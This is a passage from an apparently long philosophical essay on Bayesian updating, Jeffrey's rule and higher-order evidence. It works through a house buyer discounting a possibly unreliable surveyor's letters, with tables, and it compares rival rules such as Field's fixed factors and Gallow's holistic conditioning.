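The software fault gives H a credence of 4.90/9.00 = 0.54, as before. The flood gives it 4.90/17.20, or about 0.28. Before the report, news of the flood would have lowered the buyer's credence in H from 0.5 to 0.25, so the favourable letter now counts for very little. A two-cell update on H and not-H would have left that credence at 0.75.

The flood also raises the credence in G to 0.94 rather than 0.9, because it suggests that the house is unsound, and a favourable letter about an unsound house suggests that something went wrong with the letter. A buyer who put 0.9 into the short formula would miss this effect.

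The same method corrects the earlier result for the bribe. A bribe to write "sound" implies G, so when the buyer learns of it, their probability now falls to 0.3, as it should, instead of stopping at 0.79.

### The buyer has to recognise the fault

Including G helps when the buyer has not foreseen a fault but can recognise it when told about it. Suppose instead that the agency had said only that it changed its document system on Monday. A buyer who sees no connection between document systems and wrong addresses will think this news equally likely whether or not G is true, so their credence stays at 0.1 in G and 0.9 in H.

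If a friend then explains that the change mixed up the addresses, the buyer can make the full discount and go to 0.54. The buyer has kept the credence of 0.5 in H given G, and learns from the explanation when to use it. After a two-cell update, the explanation would have made no difference.

Sturgeon's milk taster is a harder case because she may never connect her blocked nose with her belief about the milk. She thinks she judged the milk by taste, so she doesn't treat news of the blocked nose as evidence for G. Her belief would therefore stay the same even if the partition included G, which is the verdict Sturgeon defends. Anyone who thinks she ought to doubt the milk must criticise her opinion about how she judged it, because she updated correctly given that opinion.

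### Reassurance can be faulty too

The theorem about rigid updates also applies to the four cells of H and G, so news that is independent of all four will leave the probabilities of H and G unchanged.

This causes trouble when the buyer's opinion of G depends on another source. Suppose that after the software news, with H at 0.54 and G at 0.9, a clerk rings to say that this letter went to the right address. The buyer responds with a Jeffrey update on G and not-G, which lowers G to 0.1 and brings H back to 0.9. The buyer then learns that the clerk had not opened the file. Whether a clerk opens a file doesn't depend on the state of the house or the letter, so this news is independent of all four cells. The buyer therefore keeps H at 0.9, when it should return to 0.54.

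This is Weisberg's puzzle again, with G in place of H and the clerk in place of the surveyor, and it has the same solutions. The buyer can condition on what the clerk said, or add a second catch-all for anything that might have made the call independent of the truth about the letter. The second catch-all doubles the number of cells to eight, and if someone vouches for the clerk, the buyer may need a third.

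*Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* describes a similar series. An assistant says the evidence suggests the butler did it, but the assistant's track record may suggest that this testimony is weak. The doubts need not stop at any level. In practice, the buyer can stop when they run out of sources, because they need a catch-all only for each source that has changed their opinion.

### Whether G can cover the buyer's own mistakes

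The buyer can also be at fault. Perhaps they fell in love with the garden on Monday and gave the letter too much weight. News of this is higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. In "Hypoxia", one of its main examples, a pilot is flying a small unpressurised plane, where a lack of oxygen could impair her reasoning.

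If G covers only faults on the agency's side, the buyer's infatuation is independent of all four cells, so learning of it will have no effect. Konek points out that Jeffrey's rule already requires people to take the credences an experience produces at face value rather than dismiss them as the result of "momentary mania". A buyer who doubts they can do this might widen G to include mistakes in their own response to the letter.

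The widened G gives the wrong correction, however, because a good verdict is still evidence even if the buyer overrates it. Suppose the letter deserved a Bayes factor of 5 where the link holds, but the buyer gave it 17. The cells where G is false should then have been 0.75 and 0.15, and the credence in H should have been 0.8. On learning of the mistake, the buyer should lower the credence to 0.8, not return it to 0.5.

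A worse problem is that the buyer filled in all four cells in the same mood. If the garden also led them to put 0.09 on "sound, G true" and 0.01 on "not sound, G true", their credence in H given G is 0.9. This is the credence they would adopt on learning that their judgement was bad, and it came from that same judgement.

If the buyer adds the proposition that they have misjudged the four cells, they get eight cells, which they can also misjudge. They could instead define G to cover mistakes in every credence they now have, including their credence in G. This can be coherent, since a person can have a credence of 0.1 that some of their credences are badly wrong, as long as the figures add up. But when the buyer learns of a mistake, they still have to work out the correction from credences they now have reason to doubt.

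A catch-all can cover faults in itself, but it cannot be relied on to correct them, so the correction has to come from a judgement that the fault did not affect. Before the letter arrives, the buyer can write down how much weight the letter would deserve, or ask a friend who has not seen the garden to fill in the cells.

### Choosing a credence for G

The credence in G has to be at least as high as the credence that one or more of the known faults has occurred. The agency's record can help with the rest. Suppose half the houses it surveys are sound. On the figures used here, about 5.6% of its favourable letters are wrong when the link to the truth holds, and 50% are wrong when something has cut it. If 10% of its favourable letters have turned out to be wrong, the share g with a broken link satisfies

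0.5g + 0.056 × (1 − g) = 0.1,

which makes g about 0.1. This share is an estimate of the credence the buyer should have in G after receiving a favourable letter. It allows for causes that nobody has identified, because the record counts every wrong letter whatever made it wrong. It does not allow for software that the agency installed last week, so the buyer should add something for recent changes.

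Without a record, the buyer has to start from a credence in G before the letter and decide how the letter should change it. That depends on how often a broken process produces the answer "sound", which nobody can know for a fault they cannot describe. This rate makes only a moderate difference to the credence in H, as it did for D. If the credence in G starts at 0.1, the credence in H after the letter is between 0.86 and 0.94.

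The choice matters more when signs of a fault appear. The next table shows results for several credences in G that the buyer might have after the report, if they then learn something 81 times as likely if G is true as if it is false.

| q(G) | q(H) | Credence in H after the sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

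A buyer who starts with G at 0.3 gains less from a good report. A buyer who starts with G at 0.001 hardly reacts to strong evidence that the report was bad, and needs several such signs before discounting it much.

The danger is greatest with symptoms, such as a letter that misstates the number of bedrooms, because the buyer has to weigh a symptom against their earlier trust in the agency. The software news, by contrast, describes what went wrong and how often, so the buyer can judge directly that G is 90% likely given F. A low credence in G then means only that they would have thought such news very unlikely, and they still go to 0.54 when it comes.

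Neither method can correct a credence of zero. Jeffrey's rule, as Huber states it, keeps a cell at zero, so no series of symptoms can raise G. Any news that implies G also has a credence of zero, so the buyer has no conditional credences for responding to it. Raising G from 0 to 0.01 avoids this and lowers the credence in H by less than half a percentage point. When the symptom in the table appears, the buyer's credence then falls to 0.74 instead of staying at 0.94.

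## Weigh the source's later reports

On Friday the surveyor revisits the house and sends a second favourable letter. The buyer has known D since Wednesday, so they ought to ignore the letter. Jeffrey's rule permits this but does not require it, because the rule starts from the credences the buyer has after deciding how much weight to give the letter.

### Where the discount happens

*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) adapts Jeffrey's rule to ranks and calls inputs of this kind "all things considered". If the buyer's input for H is 0.9, that figure already reflects the letter, their earlier opinion of the house and everything they believe about the surveyor. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* reports that Rudolf Carnap made much the same point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s.

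Suppose two buyers updated on H and not-H on Monday and still have a credence of 0.9 in H after learning D. On Friday, one sets the second letter aside and stays at 0.9. The other multiplies the odds on H by 9, as on Monday, and reaches 81:1, or a credence of 0.988. Both have followed Jeffrey's rule. The first buyer used judgement to discount Friday's letter before applying the formula, but still has not discounted Monday's letter.

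The rule itself could discount the letter only if the input represented just what the letter contributes. The buyer's credence in D could then determine how much the letter changes their credence in H. In 1978, Hartry Field proposed a way to isolate what an experience contributes.

### A fixed weight for each experience

Field attached to each experience a proposition and a number that measures how strongly the experience supports it. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, call this number β. In their description, the person multiplies their old odds on the proposition by β, then revises their other credences by Jeffrey's rule, so β is the Bayes factor of the update. With β = 9, a credence of 0.5 in the proposition rises to 0.9, and a credence of 0.2 rises to about 0.69.

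The weight has to multiply the odds. Jeffrey once hoped to use a simpler ratio, the new credence divided by the old one, which for Monday's letter is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. But a second letter of the same weight would then raise the credence in H to 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, and no credence can exceed 1. Wagner reports in a postscript that Jeffrey later noticed the error and found a remedy, but never discussed it in print. Odds have no upper limit, so multiplying them by 9 always gives odds that correspond to a possible credence.

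Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest thinking of β as the odds that a person's sensory experience would support for someone with no prior opinion. Field's formula combines these odds with the person's existing opinion. The same formula can combine two people's opinions. If you are 40% confident that a candidate will win and a columnist is 80% confident, your odds of 2:3 and the columnist's odds of 4:1 multiply to 8:3, or about 73%. Averaging the two probabilities would give 60%.

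They prove that, among formulas with four plausible properties, only this one always makes the order of two such updates irrelevant. One of these properties is symmetry, meaning the result would be the same if you and the columnist swapped opinions. Symmetry is appropriate only when both people are equally competent and well informed, so the formula is unsuitable for a buyer who knows D.

Pettigrew and Weisberg mention weighted versions for unequal cases but do not develop them. The buyer could, for example, take the square root of the columnist's odds, which would reduce them from 4:1 to 2:1 and lower the buyer's new credence to 57%. For a worthless source, the buyer would reduce the odds to 1:1. But the buyer still has to choose the weight, so this too leaves the discount to judgement.

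### Repeated glances and lost background beliefs

Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that fixed weights give absurd results when someone has the same experience repeatedly. In the cloth example, the first glimpse raised the credence in green from 0.2 to 0.4, a Bayes factor of about 2.7. A second identical glimpse would raise the credence to 0.64, and a third to 0.83. Ten glimpses would raise it above 0.999, although the light is no better and the observer has learned nothing since the first glimpse.

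Wagner thinks this objection led philosophers to neglect a good idea. Field had treated the number as the direct effect of a physical stimulus, but Wagner argues that the mathematics doesn't require that interpretation. He takes the Bayes factor to represent what a person learns. The observer learns nothing from the second glimpse, so its factor is 1. A buyer who rereads Monday's letter should likewise use a factor of 1.

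This answers Garber's objection but gives up Field's idea that an experience determines its own weight, because two identical glimpses can now have different factors.

David Christensen's 1992 objection is closer to the buyer's problem. On Field's proposal, the result depends on the person's old credence in the proposition but not on their other beliefs. Someone who knows the light is green should learn less from a cloth's looking green than someone who thinks the light is white, yet both would use the same β. Likewise, if Friday's letter has a fixed factor of 9 for H, the buyer has to apply it whatever they know about the surveyor.

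### When the order makes no difference

Field's proposal still has the advantage that the order of two experiences cannot matter, since 9 × 2 equals 2 × 9. With Jeffrey's original inputs, order can matter. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) gives an example in which the second input "overwrites" the first. In the simplest case, both updates are on the same partition. A buyer whose inputs for H are 0.9 and then 0.6 ends with a probability of 0.6 for H, but would end with 0.9 if the inputs came in the reverse order.

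Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that inputs of this kind commute if and only if updating on either partition leaves the credences in the cells of the other unchanged. H and D are independent, so updates on H and not-H commute with updates on D and not-D. A buyer who updates in this way, moving H to 0.9 and becoming certain of D, ends with a credence of 0.9 in H in either order. But the order is irrelevant only because news about the surveyor never affects the buyer's opinion of the house.

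In *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), Wagner gives a more general result about Bayes factors. Suppose two people start with the same credences and update by Jeffrey's rule on two partitions, E₁, …, Eₙ and F₁, …, Fₘ, but in opposite orders. If both people use the same Bayes factors for the E cells, and the same ones for the F cells, they end with the same credences.

This is because each update multiplies the credence in every combination of an E cell and an F cell by a factor and then rescales, and the two people multiply by the same factors in a different order.

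Wagner also proves the converse under two conditions:

- For any two E cells, some F cell is compatible with both, meaning that its conjunction with each has a credence above zero.
- For any two F cells, some E cell is compatible with both.

When these conditions hold, two people can end with the same credences only if their Bayes factors match. The conditions fail when the two partitions are the same, because each cell is then compatible only with itself. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* points out that this excludes Garber's example, since both glimpses concern the colour of the cloth.

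### Commutativity or holism

Weisberg uses Wagner's theorem to argue that anyone who follows Jeffrey's rule must give up either commutativity or holism. In the jellybean case, the bean's appearance raises the odds on red from 1:9 to 9:1, a Bayes factor of 81.

Now suppose you learn about the red-tinted lights before you look. Bean colour and lighting form two different partitions, and all four combinations are possible, so Wagner's conditions hold. If the order of the look and the news doesn't matter, the look must again have a factor of 81. It would then raise your probability from 1/10 to 9/10, even though you already know that the lights make things look red.

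If you instead stay at 1/10, as a sensible person would, you have given the look a factor of 1. You then end at 1/10 if you hear about the lights before you look and at 9/10 if you hear about them afterwards. So you can either respect commutativity by ignoring what you know about the lights, or respect holism when you look and accept that the order affects your final opinion.

The buyer has the same choice with smaller numbers. If they always apply a factor of 9 to H, they end at 0.9 whether they learn D before or after the letter. If they instead use a factor of 1 once they know D, they end at 0.5 when they learn D before the letter and at 0.9 when they learn it after.

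Schwarz finds two gaps in Weisberg's argument. First, Garber's case does not satisfy Wagner's conditions, so Weisberg would need to show that Field's proposal fails in a case that does. The tinted lights seem to be such a case. Second, an experience need not always go with the same partition. If you know the cloth is green but are unsure about the lighting, looking at the cloth may directly change only your opinion of the lighting. Someone who knows the lighting but not the colour may instead change their opinion of the colour. Wagner's theorem assumes that both people use the same two partitions, so it does not apply if the partition for an experience depends on what the person already believes.

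### Swapping inputs and swapping experiences

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends Jeffrey's rule in another way, arguing that reversing the order of two inputs that don't commute does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them, so the different results do not show that the order of the experiences matters.

Suppose Monday's letter raises the buyer's probability for H from 0.5 to 0.9, and a letter from a second surveyor then lowers it to 0.6. The second letter has lowered the odds on H from 9:1 to 3:2, a Bayes factor of 1/6, so it must have been unfavourable. If we swap the inputs, the buyer's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.9. The letter that raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 must be mildly favourable, so it cannot be the second surveyor's letter.

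To swap the order of the letters, we have to keep each letter's Bayes factor the same. The unfavourable letter then lowers the buyer's credence from 0.5 to about 0.14, and the favourable one raises it to 0.6, the same result as before. Wagner similarly attributes the apparent problem to the assumption that two people who learn the same thing must end with the same credence in each cell.

Cassell (2019) replies in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* that Lange's argument does not save Jeffrey's framework. If Lange is right, Jeffrey's inputs differ from the propositions used in strict conditioning in a way that makes them defective. Cassell concludes that the framework is at fault either because its inputs do not commute or because they are the wrong kind of thing to expect to commute.

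Whoever is right in that dispute, Lange's point does not remove the difficulty about D. The surveyor's letter is the same whether the buyer hears about the surveyor before or after reading it, so an ordinary buyer would want to reach the same opinion of the house in both cases. The buyer may learn something different from the letter in each case, but their credence still stays at 0.9 when D comes second.

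### Fixed factors on four cells

The buyer has to choose between commutativity and this discount because the letter has a single factor for H. The buyer can instead give the letter a fixed factor for each of the four combinations of H and D. These factors are the earlier probabilities of a "sound" letter (0.45, 0.45, 0.85 and 0.05) divided by 0.05.

| Cell | Factor for a favourable letter |
|---|---|
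| House sound, D true | 9 |
| House not sound, D true | 9 |
| House sound, D false | 17 |
| House not sound, D false | 1 |

Multiplying the original credences by these factors and rescaling gives 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.05 on Monday, as before. Learning D sets the credences in the last two cells to zero. The first two cells have equal factors, so no later letter can change the ratio of their credences.

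| Event | Credence in H, factor of 9 on H and not-H | Credence in H, fixed factors on four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Monday's favourable letter | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The buyer learns D | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Friday's favourable letter | 0.988 | 0.5 |

The four-cell factors also commute. If the buyer learns D first, their credence in H is 0.5 and stays there after both letters. If both letters come first, their credence in H rises to 0.9 and then to about 0.97, and falls to 0.5 when they learn D. Pettigrew and Weisberg's proof covers all these orders because it shows that updates by multiplication commute whenever they are defined, even if some credences are zero.

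So the buyer can discount this surveyor without giving up commutativity. The factors for the four cells never change, but the Bayes factor they produce for H depends on how likely D is when the letter arrives. The next table assumes that H starts with probability 0.5 and is independent of D.

| Credence in D before the letter | Credence in H after the letter | Resulting Bayes factor for H |
|---|---|---|
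| 0 | 0.94 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Here the buyer's credence in D determines how much they discount Friday's letter, and they do not decide this separately. But the buyer had to add the fixed factors, because Jeffrey's rule alone does not require them.

When the buyer can record what the letter says, the results match those of strict conditioning. Pettigrew and Weisberg note a similar equivalence for experiences that people cannot put into words. Updating by a fixed factor works as if the person were conditioning on an exact description of the experience, with their senses supplying both the description and its probability in each cell. Pettigrew and Weisberg also say that someone who can condition on another person's stated opinion should do so.

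This arrangement would not satisfy Weisberg's strong holist. Suppose the buyer had assumed that the agency's reliable surveyors pass 5% of unsound houses, but learns on Thursday that even they pass 25%. The ratio of the last two factors should fall from 0.85/0.05 = 17 to 0.85/0.25 = 3.4. But this news is independent of all four cells, so it leaves the probability of H at 0.9, and a buyer who keeps the old factors will also overrate Friday's letter. To allow for the news, the buyer needs cells for different error rates.

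### Holding an opinion less firmly

Some philosophers think that bad news about a person's evidence should change how they respond to later evidence, rather than their present credence. Forster, in *Conditionalization, Doxastic Resilience, and Higher-Order Defeat*, discusses one such proposal, by Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen. On this proposal, a person who becomes less sure that a credence is the right one to have may keep it, but must hold it less firmly, so that new evidence changes it more easily. Forster points out that if conditioning already settles how a person should respond to new evidence, this further requirement may conflict with it. Forster proposes a more general updating rule to remove the conflict.

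Being readier to change their mind would not help a buyer who stays at 0.9 after learning D. Suppose a trustworthy second surveyor reports that the house is unsound, with a Bayes factor of 1/9. The correct update is from 0.5 to 0.1, but a buyer starting from 0.9 would have to treat the factor as 1/81 to reach 0.1. If the second report is instead favourable, with a factor of 9, the correct result is 0.9, where the buyer already is. A general readiness to change would make the buyer exaggerate both reports, when they would need to exaggerate the bad one and ignore the good one.

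### When the buyer only suspects the surveyor

Suppose that on Wednesday the buyer hears only a rumour, which raises their credence in D from 0.1 to 0.5. With the four-cell update, their credence in H falls from 0.9 to 0.72.

The effect of a second favourable letter depends on how the two letters are related. First suppose that the visits are independent. A reliable surveyor inspects the house again, and an earlier mistake doesn't affect the chance of another. An unreliable surveyor decides afresh what to write. The buyer can then use the factors of 9, 9, 17 and 1 again.

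| Cell | After the rumour | Factor | Product | After the second letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sound, D true | 0.250 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.18 |
| House not sound, D true | 0.250 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.18 |
| House sound, D false | 0.472 | 17 | 8.03 | 0.64 |
| House not sound, D false | 0.028 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

The credence in H rises to 0.82 and the credence in D falls to 0.36. Agreement between the letters is evidence that the surveyor is reliable, because a reliable surveyor who has already called the house sound has an 81% chance of doing so again on these figures, while an unreliable one writes "sound" only 45% of the time.

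Now suppose that an unreliable surveyor looks up the first letter and copies it, so that a second "sound" is certain if D is true. The probability of that report in the first two cells rises from 0.45 to 1, and the factors become 20, 20, 17 and 1. The credence in D rises to 0.55. H stays near 0.72 because the second letter supports H if the surveyor is reliable but also makes the surveyor less likely to be reliable, and the two effects almost cancel.

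An unfavourable second letter would prove that the surveyor does not copy, so D would fall to zero. The buyer would then have two conflicting letters from a reliable surveyor. Such a surveyor condemns a sound house more often than they pass an unsound one, so H would be about 0.73. The second letter hardly changes the buyer's opinion of the house, whether it is favourable or unfavourable. A buyer who suspects copying should spend the money on a different surveyor.

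Garber's repeated glance is the extreme case because the second report would be the same whatever the truth about H and D. All four factors are equal, so no credence changes. Factors are therefore fixed only for reports that are independent once we know which cell is true.

The buyer must also record the rumour carefully. Moving D from 0.1 to 0.5 changes its odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of 9. If the rumour comes before either letter, each of the four cells goes to 0.25. Two independent letters then multiply the cells by 81, 81, 289 and 1, and H ends at 370/452, or 0.82, the same as when the rumour came between the letters.

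If the rumour comes after both letters, D has already fallen to about 0.06. The rumour's Bayes factor of 9 raises it to 0.36 and again leaves H at 0.82. But a buyer who recorded the rumour as "D is 0.5" would end with H at 0.75. This buyer overstates the rumour's strength, because raising D from 0.06 to 0.5 requires a Bayes factor of about 16.

### Reports about other houses

A buyer who learns D should ignore everything this surveyor writes about any house. Learning only that one letter was faulty doesn't by itself justify ignoring the others, because the fault may have been an accident. Suppose the surveyor writes a second letter, about a house across town. Let G₁ be the proposition that, for whatever reason, what the first letter said did not depend on the truth, and let G₂ be the same proposition about the second letter.

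A fault in one report should lower the weight of another only to the extent that faults in the two could share a cause. A surveyor who skipped one inspection may have skipped the next, so the buyer has reason to trust the later report less. But if the fault was that a clerk put a letter in the wrong envelope, the buyer has no reason to think less of the next one.

Let C be the proposition that the surveyor often skips inspections, and suppose the buyer has credence 0.1 in C. C is weaker than D, since a surveyor who often skips inspections still carries out some. For each letter, the buyer's credence in G is 0.82 if C is true and 0.02 if C is false. Given whether C is true, faults in different letters are independent. The probability that any one letter has a fault is then 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1.

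Learning G₁ raises the credence in C to 0.082/0.1 = 0.82. The credence in G₂ becomes 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.02, or about 0.68. If the second house started at 0.5, a favourable letter now raises it only to

0.676 × 0.5 + 0.324 × 0.944 = 0.64,

instead of 0.9. The buyer gets this result by updating over the four combinations of the second house's soundness and G₂, with the usual factors. A buyer who applied a fixed factor of 9 to the second house alone would go to 0.9 in spite of the first fault.

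The size of this discount depends on how strongly faults cluster.

| Credence in G given C | Credence in G given not-C | Credence in G₂ after learning G₁ | Credence in the second house after a favourable letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

In every row, one letter in ten is faulty overall, so the buyer cannot work out which row applies from the agency's general error rate. They need to know whether the faults are spread evenly among surveyors or concentrated in a few.

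A fault in a later report should also reduce confidence in earlier ones. If the buyer has accepted both letters and then learns that the second was faulty, their credence in the first house should fall from 0.9 to 0.64. Finding no fault in a report increases confidence in the source's other reports, but by less. If the first letter turns out to have had no fault, the credence in G₂ falls to about 0.04, and a favourable second letter raises the credence in the second house to 0.93.

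Learning that the first verdict was false is weaker evidence against the surveyor than learning that it was faulty. If the first house proves unsound, then on the figures used here its favourable letter is equally likely to have come from a broken link or an honest mistake, so the credence in G₁ becomes 0.5. The credence in G₂ then rises to about 0.36, and a favourable letter about the second house puts the credence that it is sound at 0.79. The buyer should find out why the first verdict was wrong, because the answer could lower that figure to 0.64 or raise it to 0.93.

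The shared cause may also lie outside the surveyor. If the agency's software misdirected Monday's letters, the buyer should doubt letters that other surveyors sent through the agency that day, but not one this surveyor sent on Friday after a repair. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that a person may be a good judge of one question and a poor judge of another. If the surveyor knows nothing about thatched roofs, the buyer should discount the surveyor's other reports on thatch but give the reports on drains their usual weight, unless the ignorance about thatch suggests a more general carelessness.

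## Choose between Jeffrey's rule and its rivals

To discount the surveyor properly, the buyer has had to make choices that Jeffrey's rule permits but doesn't require, such as adding cells for the fault and using a fixed factor for each cell. Gallow, Konek and, most recently, Yablo (*Fine-Grained Evidence*, 2026) have proposed rules that leave fewer of these choices to the user.

### Evidence that depends on a background theory

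Gallow's "holistic" rule assumes that what a person learns from an experience can depend on which background theory is true. In the main example, Trick Lighting, Sabeen knows that a cube is either red or green and, before looking, gives each colour a credence of 0.5. She has credence 0.9 that the lighting is normal and 0.1 that it is a trick light, which can make a cube of either colour look red or green. The colour and the lighting are independent. When she looks, the cube appears red. She has then learned that it is red if the lighting is normal, but nothing about its colour if the light is a trick light.

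Gallow has in mind Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what they know, and that people cannot always tell whether they know something. On this view, Sabeen can be unsure what her evidence is, although her experience determines what it would be under each theory. Gallow therefore represents the experience as a list of pairs. Each pair has a theory Tᵢ and the evidence Kᵢ that she has if Tᵢ is true, and the theories form a partition. She conditions on Kᵢ within Tᵢ and keeps her old credence in Tᵢ itself:

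q(X) = p(X | T₁ and K₁) p(T₁) + … + p(X | Tₙ and Kₙ) p(Tₙ)

Her credence in red becomes 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Her credence in red given the trick light is still 0.5, so when she looks up and sees the trick light, her credence in red returns to 0.5.

A simpler proposal is that Sabeen should condition on the sentence "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", which rules out only the case where the lighting is normal and the cube is green. The buyer made the same kind of update after learning that either D is true or the house is sound.

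| Possibility | Before | Holistic rule | Conditioning on the "if" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, red | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Normal light, green | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Trick light, red | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Trick light, green | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Both updates let Sabeen return to 0.5 if she learns of the trick light. But conditioning on the sentence raises her credence in the trick light from 1/10 to 2/11. She has no reason to become more suspicious, because she thought the cube was no more likely to look red under a trick light than under normal lighting.

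A bookmaker could also exploit this. Whether the cube looks red or green, conditioning on the matching sentence lowers her credence in normal lighting from 9/10 to 9/11. Before looking, she will pay $99 for a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal. After looking, she will sell the bet back for $90, so she loses $9 whatever happens.

Gallow argues that the holistic rule avoids the best-known scheme of this kind, which comes from David Lewis and Paul Teller. Their scheme assumes that a person will learn either a proposition or its negation. Three bets built on it would cost Sabeen $99, but only if she became certain that the lighting was normal and the cube green whenever both were true. No experience in the story would make her certain of this.

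Gallow concludes that no series of bets can exploit Sabeen in this way. Avoiding one scheme is not enough to prove this, but it holds in Trick Lighting because the average of her credences after a red look and her credences after a green look equals her original credences. So if she accepts only bets that are fair by her credences at the time, her expected gain averaged over the two looks is zero, which would be impossible if she lost money in every case.

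### Letting the theories gain or lose credence

The first version of the rule never changes the credence in a theory. Suppose Sabeen thinks a trick light is twice as likely to make the cube look red as to make it look green. If the cube looks red, she should become somewhat more suspicious that there is a trick light, but the formula keeps her credence at 0.1.

Gallow's extended rule multiplies each p(Tᵢ) by a number Δᵢ, which measures how well the theory predicted the evidence. The difficulty is that the evidence differs from theory to theory. Gallow therefore compares theories only on evidence that they share. Sabeen has learned that the cube looks red whichever lighting she is under, so she can use that. For a piece of shared evidence S,

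Δᵢ = p(S | Tᵢ) / p(S | one of the theories on which she has learned S).

A theory on which she has not learned S gets the value 1. If several pieces of evidence are shared, Δᵢ is an average of these ratios, each weighted in proportion to the prior credence in the group of theories that share that evidence. Gallow proves that the new credences still sum to 1.

In the example, the red look had a probability of 2/3 under the trick light and 1/2 under normal lighting, or 0.517 overall. The credence in the trick light rises to 0.1 × 0.667/0.517, or about 0.13, and the credence in red is 0.94 instead of 0.95.

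Order can still matter, because conditioning within a broad theory shifts credence between the narrower theories it includes. Gallow's remedy is for Sabeen to keep her original credences and a list of everything she has learned, stored as pairs of a theory and its evidence. Each time she learns something new, she combines the new list with the old one and updates her original credences on the combined list. To combine two lists, she conjoins each theory from the first with each theory from the second, and pairs each conjunction with the conjunction of the two theories' evidence. The order of the lists doesn't affect the result.

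This also solves the problem of Garber's repeated glimpses. If the buyer rereads Monday's letter, joining the letter's pairs to themselves gives the same list, so no credence changes. However, the buyer must keep their original credences and a full record of the evidence, while Jeffrey's rule needs only their present credences.

The holistic rule improves on strict conditioning when the buyer might have misread the letter. Let M again be the proposition that the buyer was too tired to read properly, with credence 0.05. The buyer has learned R, that the surveyor said the house is sound, if M is false, and nothing if M is true. With the earlier figures, the rule gives a credence of 0.88 in H and 0.97 in R. Conditioning on "the letter seemed to say 'sound'" gave the same figures but left the buyer certain of that proposition, whereas the holistic rule leaves them certain only that either they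 were too tired or the letter said "sound". If they learn M, their credence in R falls back to 0.45, its value before the letter came.

The extended rule can miss evidence of tiredness in the same example. If a tired buyer would seem to read "sound" whatever the letter said, the buyer's apparent reading is some evidence of tiredness, and conditioning on it would raise the probability of M from 0.05 to about 0.10. The extended rule leaves it at 0.05 because the buyer has learned nothing if M is true, so M and its rivals share no evidence by which the buyer could compare them.

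### Whether the holistic rule is a special case of Jeffrey's

Huber points out that both versions of Gallow's rule are instances of Jeffrey's. For each theory Tᵢ, the cells are "Tᵢ and Kᵢ" and "Tᵢ and not Kᵢ". The first gets the credence p(Tᵢ), multiplied by Δᵢ in the extended version, and the second gets zero. In Trick Lighting, this puts 0.9 on "normal and red", 0 on "normal and green" and 0.1 on "trick light", and Jeffrey's formula then gives 0.95 for red. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, Miller's later paper, proves the same result at greater length and adds that the holistic rule is rigid on these cells.

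The holistic rule is a special case of Jeffrey's rule, so anything it achieves is also available to someone who uses Jeffrey's. This refutes Gallow's claim that Jeffrey's rule cannot accommodate undercutting. It does not make the holistic rule redundant, because Jeffrey's rule accepts almost any inputs, so good and absurd rules alike can easily be special cases of it. Miller grants that "Contrarian Conditionalization", which has people condition on the negation of whatever they learn, is also a special case, as is a "Dogmatic" rule of ignoring all evidence.

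How a rule selects from the inputs that Jeffrey's rule permits matters more. Miller concedes that Gallow's rule appears to have an advantage here. Given the buyer's old credences and the list of pairs, Gallow's rule determines the new credence of every cell, whereas a four-cell Jeffrey update leaves the buyer to set those credences.

Rigidity is the more practical worry. If the buyer lists only D and not-D as theories and then learns of the agency's software fault, the news has no effect, just as under a four-cell update on H and D. Gallow's rule provides a discount only for faults on the list, so the buyer still needs something like the generic defeater G to cover the rest.

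Miller thinks the extended rule has further problems. If n faults can occur together, the user needs at least 2ⁿ theories. Jeffrey's rule needs partitions just as fine, but its user doesn't have to treat every combination of faults as a theory on which the evidence depends.

Another objection comes from the anti-sceptical tradition of G. E. Moore. Suppose someone thinks the lighting is equally likely to be normal or red, and has a credence of 1/5 that a hat is red. Mooreans think that seeing the hat could properly raise this credence to 9/10. Under the first version of Gallow's rule, it rises only to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Under the extended version it rises even less, because the hat is more likely to look red in red lighting than in normal lighting, so the credence in normal lighting falls. Conditioning on R limited the buyer's credence in a similar way, and such a limit is welcome when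 the source is a stranger's letter.

Miller's objection about uncertainty is harder to answer. Under Gallow's rule, Kᵢ is certain given Tᵢ. If the buyer's pair is "if D is false, the house is sound", confirming that D is false makes them certain that the house is sound, although even reliable surveyors make mistakes. The buyer can avoid this by taking R as the evidence instead. Someone looking at a cloth by candlelight may have no such proposition to use. They might be certain about the light, their eyes and everything else, and still reasonably be unsure whether the cloth is green. An anonymous referee suggested to Miller that the rule could give weights to several possible pieces of evidence within each theory. Miller replies that unless someone explains where the weights come from, this is just Jeffrey's rule in another notation.

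### Konek's rule

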